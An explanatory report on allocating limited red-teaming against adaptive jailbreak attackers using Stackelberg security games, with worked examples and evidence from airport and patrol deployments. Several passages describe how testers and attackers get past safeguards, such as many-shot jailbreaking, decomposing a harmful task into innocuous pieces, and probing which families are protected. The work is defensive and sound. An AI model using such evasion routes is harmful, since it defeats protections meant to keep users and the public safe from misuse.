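# Allocating limited red-teaming against adaptive jailbreak attackers with Stackelberg security games

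## Limited red-teaming and attackers who adapt

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model, by hand or with automated tools, to find its failures before or after release. Much of it looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs or conversations that get a model to produce what its developer built safeguards to prevent, such as working malware or help with a weapon. Developers don't have enough testers or time to try every attack, so they have to choose where to test, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem for about two decades using Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a division of scarce resources and an attacker responds to it.

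Red-teaming protects a model only if someone fixes the flaws that testers find. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 (the safety report that accompanies the release) describes one way to do this. A probe reads the model's internal activity to screen all traffic for signs of hacking. It passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests, and the system can then block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier partly on attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. A jailbreak that testers find, and variations on it, can therefore become training data for the classifier.

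A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to perform one harmful task, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all harmful tasks in a domain. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one can cause harm at scale without breaking the safeguards again each time.

### Why testing cannot cover every input

Red-teamers cannot test every possible input. If a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^50 possible inputs just ten pieces long, and current models accept inputs of many thousands of pieces. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

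Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, point out that an attack can depend on the wording of a prompt, the conversation before it, the documents the model has retrieved and the tools it may use. An instruction that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when the model can run code. Paraphrases of a blocked prompt may still work, and later training can undo existing protection. New capabilities also make new attacks possible. Longer context windows, for example, allowed many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the input with demonstrations of the forbidden behaviour.

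Majumdar and Chavan also cite a proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. They answer that real defenders update their guardrails, and they show that under favourable conditions, finding and fixing attacks eventually reaches each one. But if the attack surface keeps growing, some attack can still be open at every moment, and a developer deciding whether to release a model next week needs to know how exposed it will be then.

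Testers therefore work with attack families. Each family is a group of related jailbreaks, or a whole harm domain, that a developer can test as a unit, such as ransomware or requests about illegal drugs. Grouping turns an endless list of inputs into one short enough to plan with. But a family can only be tested to a degree, since a team can spend a month on ransomware and still miss a phrasing that works. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using a security game to assign evaluators, also starts from the observation that existing red-teaming gives only partial coverage.

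### How developers divide the work now

Developers divide testing by harm domain and by type of tester. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports on single harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. Separate evaluations cover longer conversations, child safety, mental health, election integrity and hacking. Within hacking, the company's automated attacker covers ransomware, large-scale data theft, exploitation of known software flaws, remote control of compromised machines, and self-replication.

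The testers range from members of the public to government specialists. The table shows the testing effort Anthropic reported for the cyber safeguards of two models in 2026.

| Tester | Safeguards under test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, run with the security firm Gray Swan | A version close to Fable 5's, on Claude Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
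| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours; later, some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 manual and automated prompts | No output fit for use as a weapon |
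| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 24 code scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two questions |

Some hours of testing clearly find more than others. A thousand hours of public effort in the bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks, while the UK institute's specialists found a broader technique within about an afternoon. The comparison is rough, because the institute's early success was on single questions, while the bounty required participants to complete whole tasks. Bounty participants also had no programmatic access to the model, which ruled out heavy automation, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. The institute warned against using its own hours to measure how robust the safeguards were, because its staff had spent much of that time adapting their methods to a new kind of test.

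Automated attackers cost less per attempt and can return to an earlier point in a session to try something else. Anthropic's is a language model without safety training that acts as a human red-teamer. In the September tests, it could make up to 400 calls to the target model in each session and could detect when the safeguards blocked it. SC World reported that an attacker of this kind had a success rate of 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that the tasks were mostly simple and did not represent real cyber misuse.

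Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before its launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Even so, one jailbreak technique was serious enough to prompt US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the model returned at the start of July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This result is encouraging for a known attack, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has reported yet.

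Developers can also protect a model by blocking more requests. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or low-risk requests that its filters refuse out of caution, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin means the filters refuse more of customers' work, including defensive security work. Better knowledge of a model's real weaknesses would let a developer narrow the margin where it adds little protection.

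On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and kept a less restricted version of the same model for approved organisations. Three weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

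Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. Those employees came from the teams that build the models, so each hour they spend on safeguards takes time away from that work. However large the total budget, the company must still decide whether to put the next hundred hours into ransomware, biology or a language that few of the testers speak.

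### Why an average failure rate is a poor guide

A model's overall failure rate is a limited guide to where red-teaming should go. Published rates are usually averages over many kinds of request, which can hide large differences between them. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production safeguards, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful single requests, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from one domain, illegal substances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that in longer conversations the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations.

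This matters more when the attacker can choose the domain. Suppose a developer tests 16 harm domains equally, and the model fails 1% of the time in 15 of them and 65% of the time in the last. The average failure rate is 5%, which is also how often an attacker who picks domains at random would succeed. An attacker who has found the weak domain would succeed 65% of the time. A model that fails 5% of the time in every domain has the same average but calls for a very different testing plan.

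Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and developers can ban accounts that keep trying, but a failure rate that looks negligible per request can still be a serious weakness against a persistent attacker.

Attackers also change targets when defences change. If the developer repairs the weak domain in the example, the average drops to 1%, and the people who were exploiting it start looking elsewhere. Logs of past attacks are an unreliable guide for the same reason, because they record where attackers went when the defences were different.

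The contractors at Trajectory Labs showed this on a small scale when they tested Fable 5.1. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the harmful objective, so the testers split the task into pieces that looked defensive or educational and never showed the model the target. Of the ten such sessions they reported, four produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic did not regard this as a serious failure, since its policy allows the individual requests and it expects weaker models to do about as well unaided. That seems a reasonable assessment of the harm. But a count of refusals on plainly harmful prompts would have missed this route, which skilled people found in 74 hours. Trained attack systems can run the same kind of search at much larger scale.

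Failure rates also leave out how much harm each failure would cause. A one-in-a-thousand success rate for attackers seeking help with a biological weapon may matter more than a one-in-ten rate for those seeking a crude phishing email. A sensible allocation has to account for how bad each failure would be, how likely testing is to prevent it, and what attackers will target after the testing.

### Games, payoffs and hard problems

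Game theory provides a way to write those considerations down. A game is any situation in which each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Here, a developer chooses whether to test for hacking or fraud, an attacker chooses which to attempt, and the outcome depends on both choices.

A payoff is a number for how good or bad a result is for one party. For instance, the developer might put its loss at 10 if an attacker targets hacking and testers haven't covered it, and at zero if they have. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is a step towards supplying these numbers. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times worse than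 the one below.

Payoffs of this kind change over time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. That jailbreak would have rated as severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale also mostly measures the harm done, which is the defender's payoff and not the attacker's. An extortion gang and a bored teenager would value the same jailbreak very differently, and the developer usually does not know which it is facing.

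A pure strategy is a single allocation, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations. With one tester and two attack families, hacking and fraud, the developer could flip a coin to decide which family to test. An attacker who knows about the coin but not how it landed then has an even chance of choosing the tested family. If the developer always tested hacking, the attacker could choose fraud.

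Finding the best strategy can be NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, unless P = NP, an open conjecture that most computer scientists believe is false. Suppose a developer has 100 test suites, each covering several attack families with some overlap, and time to run 20 of them. There are more than 10^20 ways to choose, and the general problem of picking the suites that cover the most important families is NP-hard. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so special cases can still be easy. For example, if each suite covered exactly one family, the developer could rank the suites by importance and run the top 20.

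When an exact answer is too hard to compute, an algorithm may still be proven to always reach at least a certain fraction of the best possible value. This fraction is called its approximation ratio. If the best 20 suites would cover families with a total weight of 80, an algorithm with a ratio of one half will find 20 suites that cover a total weight of at least 40. It may do much better in practice.

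This leaves two questions for a developer dividing a red-teaming budget. The first is whether the allocation problems developers face in practice have enough structure to be solved exactly, or whether they can only be solved approximately. The second is whether either kind of guarantee still holds when nobody knows the attacker's payoffs.

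## The commitment model and a worked allocation

In a security game, a defender protects some of a set of targets and an attacker picks one target to attack. Researchers developed the model for physical security. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) studies how best to randomise police officers, dog patrols and checkpoints, because attackers can exploit predictable patterns. Los Angeles International Airport was already using such a method. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists other systems that scheduled air marshals, US Coast Guard patrols, public transport fare inspections and wildlife protection patrols.

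### Targets, testers and payoffs

In red-teaming, the targets are attack families and the defender's resources are testers, such as an expert, a team or an automated tool. A tester may work on one family or run a test suite that covers several. A mixed strategy gives each family i a coverage x_i, the probability that the developer tests and protects it. Suppose one suite covers hacking and fraud, another covers fraud and illegal drugs, and the developer flips a coin to decide which to run. Fraud then has coverage 1, and hacking and drugs have coverage 1/2 each.

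Each family has four payoffs: one each for the defender and the attacker if the attacked family is covered, and one each if it is uncovered. The model requires only that coverage help the defender and hurt the attacker. The developer might still lose something from a blocked fraud attempt, because staff have to investigate it. The attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, cite earlier work on terrorism which found that attackers also care about the cost of mounting an attack and its propaganda value, and the defender may not care about either.

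The expected payoff from an attack on family i is x_i times the covered payoff plus (1 − x_i) times the uncovered payoff. In the simplest version, both sides receive zero from a covered attack, while an uncovered attack gives the defender a loss of L_i and the attacker a gain of G_i. The defender's expected loss is then L_i(1 − x_i), and the attacker's expected gain is G_i(1 − x_i).

Parts of the standard model fit red-teaming badly. In the model, a second guard at a covered target adds nothing, but a second red team often finds jailbreaks that the first one missed. The model's attacker also strikes only one target, and some results change for attackers who strike several. The model is still worth working through because it shows clearly what commitment and randomisation can do.

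### Why it helps to commit first

Committing means fixing a strategy before the other player moves and letting that player find out what it is. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) use a small game in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* to show why committing helps. One player, the leader, chooses a row, and the other, the follower, chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

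| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader should choose U, which gives one point more than D in either column. The follower can work this out and chooses L, so the leader gets 2. The pair (U, L) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone.

Now suppose the leader commits to D before the follower moves. The follower does better with R, so the leader gets 3. Playing D lowers the leader's payoff by one point, but the resulting change in the follower's choice raises it by two.

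A mixed strategy does better still. If the leader commits to U with probability 49% and D with probability 51%, the follower still prefers R, and the leader's expected payoff is 3.49. Moving closer to an even split raises that payoff towards 3.5. At an exactly even split, the follower is indifferent between the columns, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower chooses R but only 1.5 if the follower chooses L.

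Game theorists usually settle such ties in the leader's favour. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower responds optimally to whatever the leader commits to and breaks ties in the way that is best for the leader, who could not do better with any other commitment. The main purpose of the tie-breaking rule is to make sure that a best commitment exists. Without it, the leader in this game could always gain a little by moving closer to the tie, from 49% to 49.9% and so on. In practice, the leader can stop slightly short of the tie and lose almost nothing, although this does not work in every security game.

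Kroer (2022) proves in *Lecture Note 16* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. The leader can always commit to the strategy from the best Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium response is still optimal, and under the tie-breaking rule, the follower picks a different optimal response only if it is at least as good for the leader. Committing to a pure strategy can hurt the leader, however. For example, a player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors loses to an opponent who responds with paper.

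The follower also has to believe the commitment. Once the follower has settled on R, the leader would gain a point by switching to U. A developer that announces a testing policy is similarly tempted to move its testers once attackers have reacted, and if attackers expect that move, the developer loses the benefit of commitment.

### One linear program per target

The standard method finds the best commitment by solving one linear program for each response the follower could make, with that response held fixed. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables, and computers can solve even large ones quickly. A single linear program can't represent the leader's whole problem because the follower's response jumps from one option to another as the commitment changes.

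For the game above, let p be the probability that the leader plays U. The follower will choose L only if p is at least 1/2. Within that range, the leader's payoff is 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1 and gives 2. The follower will choose R only if p is at most 1/2. Within that range, the leader's payoff is 3 + p, which is highest at p = 1/2 and gives 3.5. The best commitment is therefore p = 1/2, since 3.5 is larger than 2.

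In a security game, the attacker's possible responses are the targets, which here are the harm domains. For each domain, the developer finds the allocation that maximizes its own payoff if that domain is attacked, under the constraint that no other domain is more attractive to the attacker. With 16 domains, there are 16 optimization problems to solve. Some may have no solution, because no allocation makes that domain the attacker's best target. The developer drops those, and the best of the remaining solutions is the optimal commitment. Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* shows that the separate problems can be merged into one.

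The programs can become very large if they include a variable for every possible assignment of testers. When the testers are interchangeable and each covers one family, the developer can instead use one variable per family, the probability that it is covered. This shortcut can fail when a test suite covers several families.

### Three attack families and one tester

Suppose a developer is worried about three families of misuse: hacking, fraud and illegal drugs. An attack on an unprotected family causes the developer a loss of 6, 3 or 2 respectively, and the attacker gains the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. The developer has one tester, who can fully protect one family.

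In a zero-sum game, the attacker always picks the family with the highest expected loss for the developer. The developer therefore needs to solve only one linear program: minimise this loss, v, subject to v being at least 6(1 − x_1), 3(1 − x_2) and 2(1 − x_3), and total coverage being at most 1.

One way to solve it is to add coverage a little at a time, always to the family that currently has the highest expected loss. Hacking comes first, and half a unit of coverage lowers its expected loss from 6 to 3, the same as fraud's. From there the developer has to cover both, because lowering one alone would send the attacker to the other. Another sixth of a unit on hacking and a third on fraud lower both losses to 2 and use up the budget. The resulting allocation is x = (2/3, 1/3, 0), with an expected loss of 2.

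The same answer comes from algebra. Every family that gets coverage must end up with the same expected loss, because coverage on a family the attacker has no reason to choose would do more good elsewhere. Setting L_i(1 − x_i) = v gives

x_i = 1 − v/L_i

for each family whose loss is above v, and zero for the rest. Adding up the three coverages gives 3 − v(1/6 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 3 − v. This must equal 1, so v = 2. No allocation can do better, since bringing the loss below 2 would take more than 2/3 of a unit on hacking and more than 1/3 on fraud, which is already over budget.

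Korzhyk and colleagues derive a more general version of this formula for games in which each resource covers one target. A target's coverage is the amount by which the attacker's payoff from attacking it uncovered exceeds the common level, divided by the amount by which full coverage would reduce that payoff. Under a mild condition on the payoffs, this strategy is the defender's only optimal one.

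The table compares the optimum with some simpler rules.

| Allocation | Coverage of hacking, fraud, drugs | Expected loss on each | Attacker's choice | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | Any of them | 2 |
| Proportional to loss | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 2.73, 2.18, 1.64 | Hacking | 2.73 |
| Everything on hacking | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 2 | Fraud | 3 |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4, 2, 1.33 | Hacking | 4 |

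Uniform coverage does worst. Dividing the effort in proportion to the losses is much better, but it puts 2/11 of the budget on drugs, which the attacker wasn't going to attack. Putting the whole budget on hacking protects the most dangerous family completely but leaves fraud unprotected.

The optimal allocation leaves drugs untested, which is right only if the loss from drugs really is 2. If it were 2.5, the attacker would target drugs and the developer would lose 2.5. A developer who knew the right figure would move about a ninth of the budget to drugs and hold the loss to 2.22. So a moderate error in one payoff can matter, though in this case it raises the loss less than uniform coverage would.

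### What an attacker learns by probing

The loss of 2 depends on the attacker knowing the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, note that most security game models assume this, including those behind the deployed systems they cite. The assumption is often reasonable at an airport, where someone who watches for a month may learn that dogs patrol a terminal two days out of three without learning whether they will be there tomorrow.

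A released AI model is much easier to inspect. Anyone with an account can try requests from each family and see which ones the safeguards block. If the tester drew hacking, the attacker turns to fraud and the developer loses 3. If the tester drew fraud, the attacker turns to hacking and the developer loses 6. The lottery that seemed optimal now has an expected loss of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4, twice the loss calculated under the commitment model. Randomising no longer helps, because the developer would lose only 3 by testing hacking for certain.

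Korzhyk and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. Committing to a probability distribution over allocations differs from picking an allocation at random and committing to it, because in the second case an observant attacker will know which allocation was picked.

Real attackers fall somewhere in between. A blocked request shows that a safeguard exists, but not whether it would withstand a skilled attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's specialists needed hours to find a jailbreak for Fable 5. Developers can also ban accounts that probe too much. Suppose a fraction q of attackers discover the draw and the rest know only the probabilities. The developer then loses 2 + 2q on average with the lottery, and 3 by always testing hacking. In this example, randomising is worthwhile only if fewer than half of attackers can find out what the developer protected. Automated tools that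 can make hundreds of attempts in a session raise that fraction.

Even a small leak can greatly reduce the defender's payoff. Xu and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. Without a leak, the best coverage is 2/3 on each of the first two targets and 1/3 on each of the others, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0. Now suppose the attacker can see whether the first target has a guard. If the defender protects the first two targets together two-thirds of the time and the other two together the rest of the time, seeing one target reveals the status of all four, and the payoff falls to −4/3. Mixing the pairs more thoroughly, with the same coverage for each target, raises it to −8/9. The best response to the leak is to guard the first target every time and randomise over the others, which raises the payoff to −1/3.

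When information leaks, it matters which families a developer protects together, as well as how often it protects each one. If the same suite always covers hacking and fraud, an attacker who finds that the hacking safeguards are strong can guess that the fraud safeguards are too. Leaks also make the best allocation harder to compute. Xu and colleagues prove that a key step of the calculation becomes NP-hard even when each guard covers one target, but it stays manageable if only a few targets can leak.

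### Testing once and reviewing every week

Before release, the developer usually draws a test allocation only once. It chooses where to test, fixes what the testers find and releases the model, and attackers then have months to study the result. Outsiders cannot check the probabilities from a single draw, so they would have to trust the developer's account of them. Randomising at this stage makes sense mainly against attackers who must choose an attack family before they can probe the model, for example because building tools for that family takes weeks.

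Random review after release is closer to an airport patrol. Each week the developer could draw lots to decide whether its human reviewers read suspicious traffic about hacking or about fraud. An attacker who has tracked past bans might know the probabilities, but would have to act before learning which topic the reviewers were reading that week. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the usual justification for commitment is that the defender can establish a reputation over time for playing a particular mixed strategy.

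A simple inspection game in Kroer's notes illustrates the value of such a reputation. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting someone who is honest. If cheating goes undetected, the inspector loses 10 and the cheater gains 1. If it is detected, the inspector loses 6 and the cheater loses 9. When both move at the same time, the inspector inspects 10% of the time, the other player cheats 20% of the time, and the inspector loses 2 on average. An inspector who can commit to the same 10% rate loses only 0.1 on average, assuming the other player, who is indifferent between cheating and honesty at that rate, chooses honesty. A slightly higher rate makes honesty strictly better for the other player.

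In AI review, a lottery like the one in the worked example works only if the attacker cannot see the current draw. A reviewer who silently reads logs and bans accounts later meets that condition better than a filter that blocks requests immediately. Protection must also move with the reviewers, as it does when repeated review shifts a limited amount of attention. A repaired jailbreak normally stays repaired, so repeated red-teaming instead builds up protections that attackers can probe. The lottery therefore suits review better than repair.

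### Attackers who misjudge the probabilities

Attackers who have seen only a few draws will estimate the probabilities imperfectly. In a zero-sum game, these errors cannot hurt a defender who plays the optimal strategy, because the defender has already planned for the worst response. In the worked example they make no difference, since every family gives the attacker an expected payoff of 2.

Sometimes the defender gains from the attacker's mistakes. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, describe a zero-sum game in which the optimal commitment guarantees the leader a payoff of 1/2. If the follower has seen only one draw and takes it at face value, the leader gets 3/4 on average. This advantage shrinks exponentially as the follower sees more draws. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal against Diligent Attackers* concludes that, in zero-sum security games,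 a defender who plans against a perfectly informed attacker does almost as well as possible against one who has gathered a reasonable number of observations.

The problem is worse when the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses. The best commitment then often makes the attacker exactly indifferent between a response the defender can tolerate and a much worse one, so a small error in the attacker's estimate of the commitment can tip the choice. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader should get 1/2, but a follower working from a finite sample picks the bad response about half the time, and the leader's average payoff drops to about zero. More observations do not solve this, because at an exact tie even a tiny error can change the response. They therefore move the commitment slightly away from the tie, so that the follower clearly prefers the response the leader wants.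 In their simulations of random security games with five targets, the payoff lost by doing this shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, while the unadjusted commitment did badly on average.

Bulinski and colleagues prove that this fragility is typical. If the payoffs of a finite game come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. Unstable means that the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. Zero-sum games are the exception, since they are always stable. The theorem assumes unrestricted payoffs, so it does not apply directly to security games, whose payoffs have a special structure, but Muthukumar and Sahai's simulations suggest a similar pattern there.

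A small change in the defender's strategy cannot always break a tie in its favour, either. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) presents a game with four targets and one guard, who must follow one of four fixed schedules. The defender's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is −1/3, assuming that the attacker settles a four-way tie by choosing the second target. Because of the schedules, no small change to this strategy makes that target the attacker's unique best choice, and the best the defender can get from such a change is close to −2/3. A quite different strategy gets close to −1/2. A developer whose test suites come in fixed bundles should therefore check what happens if ties go against it before relying on the equilibrium value.

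### When the order of moves makes no difference

A developer may not know whether attackers have studied its testing policy. If they haven't, the two sides are in effect moving at the same time, and a Nash equilibrium describes the situation better. The Stackelberg and Nash approaches often recommend the same strategy, and in zero-sum games they always do. In the worked example's Nash equilibrium, the developer covers hacking with probability 2/3 and fraud with probability 1/3, while the attacker targets hacking with probability 1/3 and fraud with probability 2/3. The attacker's expected payoff is 2 from either family, so it gains nothing by switching. The developer gains nothing by switching either, because full coverage would reduce its expected loss by 6 × 1/3 = 2 on hacking and 3 × 2/3 = 2 on fraud.

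Korzhyk and colleagues extend this to many games that are not zero-sum. They show that every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if the attacker strikes one target and every subset of an allowed schedule is also allowed. The subset condition means that a tester who can cover hacking and fraud together can also cover either one alone. It holds when each tester works on one family.

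Suppose, for contradiction, that an optimal commitment left the attacker with a higher payoff than the minimum to which the defender could hold it. The defender could instead start from a strategy that holds the attacker to the minimum, and trim coverage until the attacker's favourite targets were the same as before. The subset condition guarantees that the defender can trim coverage one target at a time. Each of those favourite targets would still have more coverage than under the original commitment, so the defender would do better, and the original commitment could not have been optimal. An optimal commitment must therefore hold the attacker to the minimum. In these games, every strategy that does so is also a Nash strategy, so every optimal commitment is a Nash strategy.

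The result can fail when targets come in fixed bundles. In one example from the paper, a single guard must protect either the first two targets or the last two. The defender does not much mind an attack on the first target but wants to avoid one on the second. If the attacker can observe the strategy, the guard covers the first pair only half the time, which keeps the first target tempting enough to draw the attack, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. If the attacker cannot observe the strategy, holding back coverage cannot influence the attack, so the guard always covers the first pair. The attacker then attacks the second target, and the defender's payoff is −2.

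Such cases seem to be uncommon. The same researchers generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. When the attacker could strike only one target and the subset condition was not imposed, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as they added more schedules. Failures were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets. In red-teaming, leaving a family out of a test suite is usually easy, which makes the subset condition more likely to hold. But protection may be harder to separate by family, because a classifier trained on ransomware attacks may also block some data theft, whether or not the developer planned it.

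Because of this agreement, a developer whose game meets the conditions can use the same probabilities whether or not attackers know them. The probabilities still lose their value against an attacker who can see the result of the draw.

*Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) addresses games in which the two approaches disagree. It assumes that the follower observes the leader's probabilities with some known chance. Its algorithm starts with a short list of possible commitments and finds an equilibrium among them. It then searches for a commitment that would do better against the follower's current strategy, adds it to the list and repeats until none exists. The algorithm always finishes, and in tests on games with 15 options per side it needed very few rounds. The leader generally did better when the follower was more likely to observe,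 because observation makes commitment valuable. A developer using this method would need to estimate how likely attackers are to know its policy, but in some classes of games the answer stayed the same over a wide range of estimates.

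## The proposal to assign AI evaluators by security game

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed using a Stackelberg security game to decide where an AI model's evaluators should work. The targets in their game are task domains, such as coding, medicine and law. The resources are reviewers, who may be human experts, weaker language models or teams of AI agents. The evaluating organisation commits to a randomised assignment of reviewers to domains, and the attacker looks for domains that get little attention. Each reviewer then red-teams the model in their assigned domain.

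Domains differ in how often the model fails and in how much harm a failure does. Suppose a model fails on 5% of coding requests and 0.1% of medical ones, but a medical failure does 100 times as much harm. The expected harm per request is then twice as high in medicine. Reviewers also differ in skill and cost. The game would account for these differences, and the organisation could solve it again after release as the model's uses change.

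In the proposal, the attacker can also represent uncertainty about where the model will fail by accident. This is a cautious way to plan, because accidents, unlike attackers, do not shift to the areas reviewers leave unchecked. The game is therefore better suited to deliberate misuse, and a developer worried mainly about accidents could do better by estimating where they are most likely.

The proposal is a position paper from a conference track for speculative ideas, and it reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues name several difficulties. The payoffs have to reflect rare, severe failures and not just average error, and rare failures are hard to measure. In the example above, if the medical failure rate were 0.03% instead of 0.1%, coding would deserve more attention than medicine, and it takes thousands of tests to tell those two rates apart. Human experts, weaker models and automated tests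 also make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no agreed way to represent them together as resources in one game. Many tasks combine several steps and tools, so a weakness may not belong to any single domain. The organisation would also have to learn how attackers behave from limited jailbreak logs and red-team records.

### The record in airports, aircraft and ports

Kim and colleagues' main evidence that the approach can work in practice comes from physical security. They cite systems used at Los Angeles International Airport, by the US Federal Air Marshals Service and by the US Coast Guard, and credit security games with saving the US government more than $100 million. Milind Tambe, a co-author of the proposal, helped develop these systems and co-wrote several evaluations of them.

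The Los Angeles system, ARMOR, began scheduling vehicle checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dog patrols in August 2007. Before then, police set up one checkpoint for the whole day and rotated through the roads in a fixed order, so an observer could predict the next location. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the evidence that ARMOR was an improvement. In the game model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six on a uniformly random one. That calculation assumes that the payoffs are correct and the attacker is rational. The developers also ran laboratory games in which paid volunteers played the attacker, and ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomisation in every condition they tried.

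The evidence from the airport is thinner. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive, and they give no comparable count from before ARMOR. The airport had also increased its security budget and was running several checkpoints at a time, so even a rise in seizures would have been hard to attribute to the schedule. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints or how many attackers stayed away.

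The air marshals' system, IRIS, began scheduling international flights in October 2009. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's auditors, an outside institute had already advised the service to choose flights less predictably, and the service was acting on this advice by October 2008. The schedules before IRIS were therefore probably not a naive baseline. Officials regard deterrence as one of the marshals' main contributions, but the GAO later recommended that the Transportation Security Administration look for ways to assess deterrence.

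The U.S. Coast Guard's system, PROTECT, started in Boston in April 2011. The Coast Guard reports that PROTECT eliminated the patterns in earlier patrol schedules and sent more patrols to high-value sites. Evaluators compared its schedules with human-made ones, and a team of mock attackers assessed patrols from before and after the change. This is better evidence than a calculation inside the model, but it describes patrols and expert opinions of them rather than actual attacks.

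### Where the savings come from

Economists and risk analysts at the University of Southern California, whose homeland security centre also developed ARMOR and PROTECT, estimated the savings. The table uses figures from von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*.

| System | Cost, in 2017 dollars | Median net benefit | Main source of the estimated benefit |
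|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR (airport) | $1.1 million | $29.0 million | Fewer staff at the same assumed risk |
| IRIS (air marshals) | $1.8 million | $529.8 million | Value placed on a relative gain in security |
| PROTECT (Coast Guard) | $0.7 million | $35.5 million | Reduced vulnerability of port targets |

The three net benefits add up to about $594 million, well above the $100 million that Kim and colleagues cite. Without IRIS, the total is only $64.5 million.

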